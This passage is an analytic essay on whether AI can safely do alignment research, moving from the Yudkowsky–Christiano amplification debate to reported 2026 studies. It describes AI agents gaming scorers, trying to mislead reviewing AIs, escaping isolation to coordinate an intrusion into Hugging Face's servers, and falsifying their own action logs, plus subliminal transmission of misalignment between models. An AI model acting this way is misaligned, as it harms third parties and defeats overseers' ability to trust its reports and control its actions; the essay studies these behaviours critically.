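The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following a huge set of written rules. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. Yudkowsky noted that the person inside can't use the room to order a meal they would like, because they don't understand what they are writing.

He thought amplification might create a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which many assistants each work for a short time and none of them sees the whole plan. Even if every assistant were kind, their kindness couldn't influence a plan that none of them understood. As a test case, he imagined a long series of workers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra within a day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus. As far as he could see,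 they would have to carry out the steps of a larger AI program without understanding it, and the program's goals, not theirs, would determine what happened.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimization, and he wanted to combine assistants only in ways that didn't introduce those kinds. He granted that aligned assistants could carry out a harmful optimization without meaning to. He thought the main disagreement was about how far people can divide difficult thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

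The tram problem is easy to divide because the planner understands what cost and passenger numbers mean. Alignment research may need new theory, which is harder to divide, as Yudkowsky's example of the thousand scientists suggests. The 2018 experiments don't show whether such research can be divided, because the researchers chose problems they already knew how to divide.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification can't do better than the starting system eventually would with more time. Suppose a Go network plays somewhat better when it runs longer, up to a limit. Without the rules of Go to decide who has won, training the network on the results of its own longer runs can't take it past that limit. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people, even working only in short periods, would eventually reach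 good enough answers.

### Unwanted extras

Training rewards what developers can measure, which may not be all they care about. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves the Rubik's Cube. People can easily test whether it solves the Cube, but they also want it to do nothing else. A program could pass every test and also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property people can test for.

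The problem gives careless developers an advantage. They can reward an AI for X and start training immediately, while cautious developers must first find a way to rule out anything harmful that might come with X. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to a safe project. An exact imitation of a person would avoid these difficulties because it would have no properties that the person lacked, but an inexact imitation could bring them back.

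Christiano replied that developers could use a more capable AI to oversee a less capable one and give the overseer access to the other's internal reasoning, so that it could recognise actions chosen for a harmful purpose. They could also look for situations in which an AI would behave badly, or for proof that there weren't any. He called both problems hard and said he would be largely convinced that his plan was doomed if someone showed that either was impossible to solve.

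The more capable overseer is supposed to come from the previous round, because a person working with many copies of the old assistant should be able to outthink the new one. Christiano's answer therefore works only if all the earlier rounds went well. Yudkowsky concluded that the plan couldn't produce a powerful, aligned AI unless its makers already had an aligned superintelligence.

Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but didn't see why overcoming them should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also thought that most of them would affect any approach, including MIRI's, and that MIRI's work on subjects like decision theory put off the hardest problems. Yudkowsky said he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would work to align a general AI.

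### The odds over a hundred rounds

Suppose developers go through 100 rounds, and each round has a 99 percent chance of preserving alignment. The chance that alignment lasts through all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If people find and repair nine in ten faults before the next round, a lasting fault occurs in 0.1 percent of rounds, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Christiano's approach therefore doesn't require near-perfect training if people can repair most faults between rounds.

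This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so that a fault in one does not change the chance of a fault in another. Christiano's view fits part of the calculation, because he expected failures to be separate events rather than a gradual drift. But he had reason to reject independence, since a corrigible assistant helps people with the next round and may also help them correct a fault from an earlier one.

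Yudkowsky's objections give the opposite reason to reject it. A misaligned assistant would help people check its own successor, so repairs could stop working when people most needed them. The risk is also unlikely to be the same in every round. Suppose that in one of the 100 rounds the AI first becomes able to deceive the people checking it, and that this round has only a 50 percent chance of going well. The overall chance of success then falls from 90 to about 45 percent.

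Dependence between rounds can also improve the odds. If one flaw in the training method would ruin every round, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the method has it, then there is a 99 percent chance that all 100 rounds succeed. So multiplying the risks of separate rounds is not by itself a strong argument against Christiano. His critics need a reason to expect that faults will survive the checks, or that one round will be much more dangerous than the rest.

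### Faults that pass from teacher to student

Experiments on language models now provide some evidence about whether faults carry over from one system to the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model, the teacher, an unusual trait and trained another model, the student, on the teacher's output. In one case, they told the teacher to love owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and removed any output that didn't fit a strict format. Students trained on the remaining numbers became much more likely to prefer owls, although owls never appeared in the data.

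Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, students trained on the teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked aligned. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

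This matters for amplification because distillation also trains a new model on an older model's output. The new model might still inherit a fault even if people read every answer and threw out the bad ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, that developers increasingly use language models to generate training data for improved ones.

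The effect occurred mostly when teacher and student were built from the same base model, the network that developers start from before any special training. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same point, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. Developers might therefore be able to block hidden traits by building each new assistant from a different base model.

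The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so an aligned teacher should also move its student closer to itself. That fits Christiano's hope that trustworthy assistants can produce trustworthy successors. The result is a problem mainly for plans that start with an untrustworthy model and try to clean up its output.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it. This setup is closer to one AI helping to judge the next. The teacher determined which kinds of tasks the misalignment affected most, and the data determined how much of it the student inherited.

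It isn't clear how general these results are. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say that the mechanism needs further study and that traits like a favourite animal are simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts a small set of added numbers. If that is right, developers might avoid the problem by using another method. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the claim is harder to check there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it does this training for its customers.

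Cloud and colleagues tried to filter the trait out of the data, but didn't have a person or a second AI look for and correct faults in the finished student. So their experiments show that faults can pass through a filter, but not how many would survive the kind of repair Christiano had in mind.

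## Are the AI systems that now do alignment research dangerous?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents repair faults in other models, so the early argument can now be compared with the behavior of AI systems that do alignment research.

Whether these agents support the argument depends on what "dangerous" and "alignment research" mean. "Dangerous" could mean that an AI is able to do serious damage, for example by breaking into computers, that it is inclined to do damage nobody asked for, or that it is able to end human control, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares feared most. "Alignment research" could mean repairing a known fault in one model or keeping a superintelligence safe.

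### Repairing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten faults in much smaller models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering disguised harmful requests. Public tests can already measure all ten faults.

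For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the survey and the others' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

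The program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that tells the truth 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Each fault had three to five tests, and the program combined their results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A method that closes 0.5 of the gap on each of three tests scores 0.5. A method that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

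For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the model on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. But some of the repairs were only partial. In two comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran to see which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete version closed only 23 percent and 29 percent of the gap for sycophancy.

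They also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

The contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never got to improve it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from every score. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the best one would look about five points better than it was.

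More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea. Chen and colleagues think current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. But the agents had all read a survey of human-invented methods, and they mostly stayed close to it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. The agents were good at choosing and adjusting known methods, which may be enough to fix a known fault.

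One of the experiments resembles a single round of Christiano's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, and the audit can't detect faults that nobody thought to include.

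Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

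That is a low rate, and none of the reported results depended on cheating. But Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the reviewer and the judge of suspected cheating, so any cheating it tends to overlook or excuse could be missing from the count. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic's staff and fellows did most of this work with Anthropic's models, and outsiders have yet to confirm it, although the code and tests are public.

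### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 questions with no score to improve. Most of them work at universities or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and none of the named institutions is an AI developer.

They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent received each paper's central question without the paper itself. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

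Both papers failed clearly, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those the human teams had taken. But they then tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, rejected them, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent.

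The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. So these systems were better at recognising bad research than at producing good research, as Christiano and others had hoped, but this didn't help the agents much because they couldn't think of a better approach.

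Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Neither research question was about making a superintelligence safe, and stronger models have appeared since. But if agents struggle to judge whether they have answered an ordinary research question, there is little reason to trust them with a question that people have failed to answer for decades.

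OpenAI's claims fall between these two studies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

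Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. These are the company's own figures. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and there is no separate figure for alignment research.

OpenAI nevertheless gives alignment as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. This is close to Good's hope of asking the machine for help. The company also admits, in line with the early critics' concerns, that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same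 time and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find ways into vulnerable software. It ran tens of thousands of them at once, each on its own task and supposedly unable to contact the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack that got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

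They did this to pass a test. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40 percent of its tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they thought data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to cheat that would have succeeded, but they wrongly believed the scorer would notice.

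Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of behaviour in 2008, and Soares had illustrated it with the enchanted broom. The agents had a limited goal and no apparent hostility, but they pursued it by seeking information and access far outside the task. METR also found that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. Of 533 agents that had already been in contact with the others for some hours, over 90 percent joined in, reasoning that the results would help their fellow agents.

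Agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Such cooperation is a problem for safeguards that rely on AIs staying apart, such as Bostrom's isolated oracles, or on AIs remaining opponents, as in debate. The cooperation may have a fairly ordinary explanation, however. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain situations.

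At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small trials. Whenever agents gave a reason for wanting to falsify records, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the same skills would also work on people who rely on those records.

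METR took no payment for the investigation and agreed on its questions with OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR says that, except where noted, these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. The questions didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

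### The researchers and the attackers

Most of the attackers were different systems from the ones that had done the alignment research. METR attributes about 95 percent of them to an internal OpenAI research model that the company never meant to release, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no sign that Opus 4.8, which did most of the research for Chen and colleagues and for Kirgis and colleagues, took part.

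However, Sol, the second model that Kirgis and colleagues tested, both took part in the attack and helped to investigate it. METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it had Sol agents read the records and report on them.

The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and people could check only some of them. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two collections of records. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an attacker's action was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent then defended the action by noting that the attacker's fellow agents had approved it.

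METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out, because Sol had already helped other agents do things Sol knew people didn't want. METR also says it couldn't have done the investigation in the available time without AI help. This comes close to a real case of premise 3, since people needed the AI's analysis, had a specific reason to distrust it, and couldn't check all of it. They still learned a great deal, because they could compare some of its claims with the original records. There would be no such records for checking an alignment theory for superintelligence.

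It is harder to say anything about OpenAI's research intern, because the company doesn't name the model behind it.

### Ability without inclination

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the company's new model, Astra, as "Critical" in cyber capability, the first model to reach that level. This means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model can do serious damage, whatever it is inclined to do.

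Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. To see whether it would behave similarly, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from the same test, with tempting targets nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model so far.

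If these results hold up, the more capable model also behaved better, which counts against the idea that danger simply grows with ability. A critic would reply that a very capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it mattered. OpenAI ran the tests itself in a simulated environment, so they can't rule this out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the attack and Astra's abilities as two separate signs of growing risk.

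Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low" and says that its abilities didn't exceed those of the company's most capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic's descriptions of risk have become slightly less reassuring as its models have improved. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says the model poses "very low alignment risk", but more than earlier Sonnet models did. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic again rates the risk as very low, but higher than for the models it released before Mythos Preview, as quoted in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card.

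### Which danger goes with which research

If "dangerous" means able to end human control, the early argument fails for research that repairs known faults. Opus 4.8 found useful ways to reduce deception and sycophancy in other models, and nobody has produced evidence that it could have taken control from people. It showed some inclination to misbehave, as in its eight attempts to mislead a reviewer, but monitoring caught these attempts, and they did no known harm.

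It is less clear whether systems that repair faults can do serious damage. Sol, a publicly available model released within months of Opus 4.8, took part in a real break-in, so models of roughly this generation can do damage if they have the right tools. But adjusting a small model's training data requires no skill at breaking into computers. The two abilities appeared at around the same time because developers train general models to do many things, not because one depends on the other.

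No AI has solved alignment for superintelligence, so the evidence about that task is only indirect. It supports the critics' warning that AI would be able to do damage before it could help with this kind of work. Sol could help break into a company but did no better than Opus 4.8 at open-ended research, and solving alignment for superintelligence would surely be harder than writing a good conference paper.

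There is also some reason to worry that these systems would be inclined to act dangerously. Agents went furthest outside the rules at Hugging Face because they had impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score. An AI doing alignment research might be in a similar position if people rewarded it for solving a problem it couldn't solve, and couldn't judge its solution themselves. This is only a guess, since Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents a task that was too hard for them, and those agents wrote poor papers instead of breaking into anything.

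The early writers disagreed about whether an AI could solve the alignment problem without also being able to end human control. None of these experiments tests that directly.

### Work the critics didn't mean

The critics can say that current systems are not evidence against their argument because these systems do the wrong kind of research. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that at some level of intelligence an unaligned AI would kill everyone, so people have to succeed on their "first critical try", whatever they have learned from weak systems before then.

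Yudkowsky also lowered his standard. In 2008 he wanted an AI that cared about outcomes as its makers would. He would now accept one that could carry out a decisive engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so his argument doesn't depend on demanding perfection.

When people suggest using AI only for some safe purpose, Yudkowsky usually answers either that the task actually requires dangerous intelligence or, more often, that it won't prevent somebody else from destroying the world six months later. He argues that nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to prevent others from building an unaligned superintelligence.

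By this standard, removing sycophancy from a small model hardly matters. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to research on what happens inside neural networks. He argues that if people learned that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable AI that wasn't.

He also expects many of the most serious faults to appear only in very capable systems. His rough guess is that about half of them would appear only after AIs had begun to deliberately deceive their programmers about whether they were aligned. Researchers could try to produce the later faults early to study them, but they would have to predict which ones were coming and hope that a solution for a weak system also worked in a strong one.

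Chen and colleagues concede part of this. Their agents need a test to improve on, and nobody has written tests for faults that haven't appeared yet. They suggest training a model to forecast new faults from the history of earlier models, but that model would have nothing to learn from if the worst faults had no precedent.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss AI companies' plans to have AI do alignment research. They accept that fairly weak AIs might help people understand what goes on inside other AIs, but they don't think this would be enough to make a superintelligence safe. They think an AI that could do the whole job would be too capable to trust with it.

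Yudkowsky's question in 2008 was already a request for the complete code of a good AI, so this isn't a convenient retreat after the fact. But in 2022 he more often argued, as with the sponge, that help from a safe system won't save anyone. That differs from premise 2, which is about the danger of asking a powerful system. Someone can accept the 2022 argument and still think that people should use all the safe help they can get.

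People can often check something they couldn't have invented, and machine-checked proofs are the clearest example. Yudkowsky therefore overstates his case in saying that if people can fully foresee the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. His argument is more convincing for plans whose effects depend on the whole outside world, since no checking program covers that.

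### Help that came first

People who side with Christiano and Karnofsky can reply that, as they expected, AI became useful for alignment research before it became uncontrollable. The help is cheap and works on more than toy models, since Sonnet 5 brought an early version of a leading commercial model most of the way to its released standard. If today's systems can make the next ones less deceptive, the systems involved in Yudkowsky's critical try may be quite different from the ones he imagines.

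The reply is strongest where tests can show whether a repair has worked, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise because people may miss their errors. An AI need not be hostile or even very capable to pose this danger. A company could accept its plausible but mistaken safety argument and run a system it would otherwise have kept switched off.

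Early help also has to come fast enough. One processor can try 48 repairs a day if a fault shows up after half an hour of training, but each attempt takes 144 times as long if the fault appears only after three days of continuous work. Chen and colleagues fear that slow feedback will make alignment research fall behind, since feedback on an AI's capabilities is easier to get.

The agents that speed up alignment research also speed up the rest of AI research, and OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. A company can slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the attack, but holding back one model doesn't necessarily slow the others. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to training other models.
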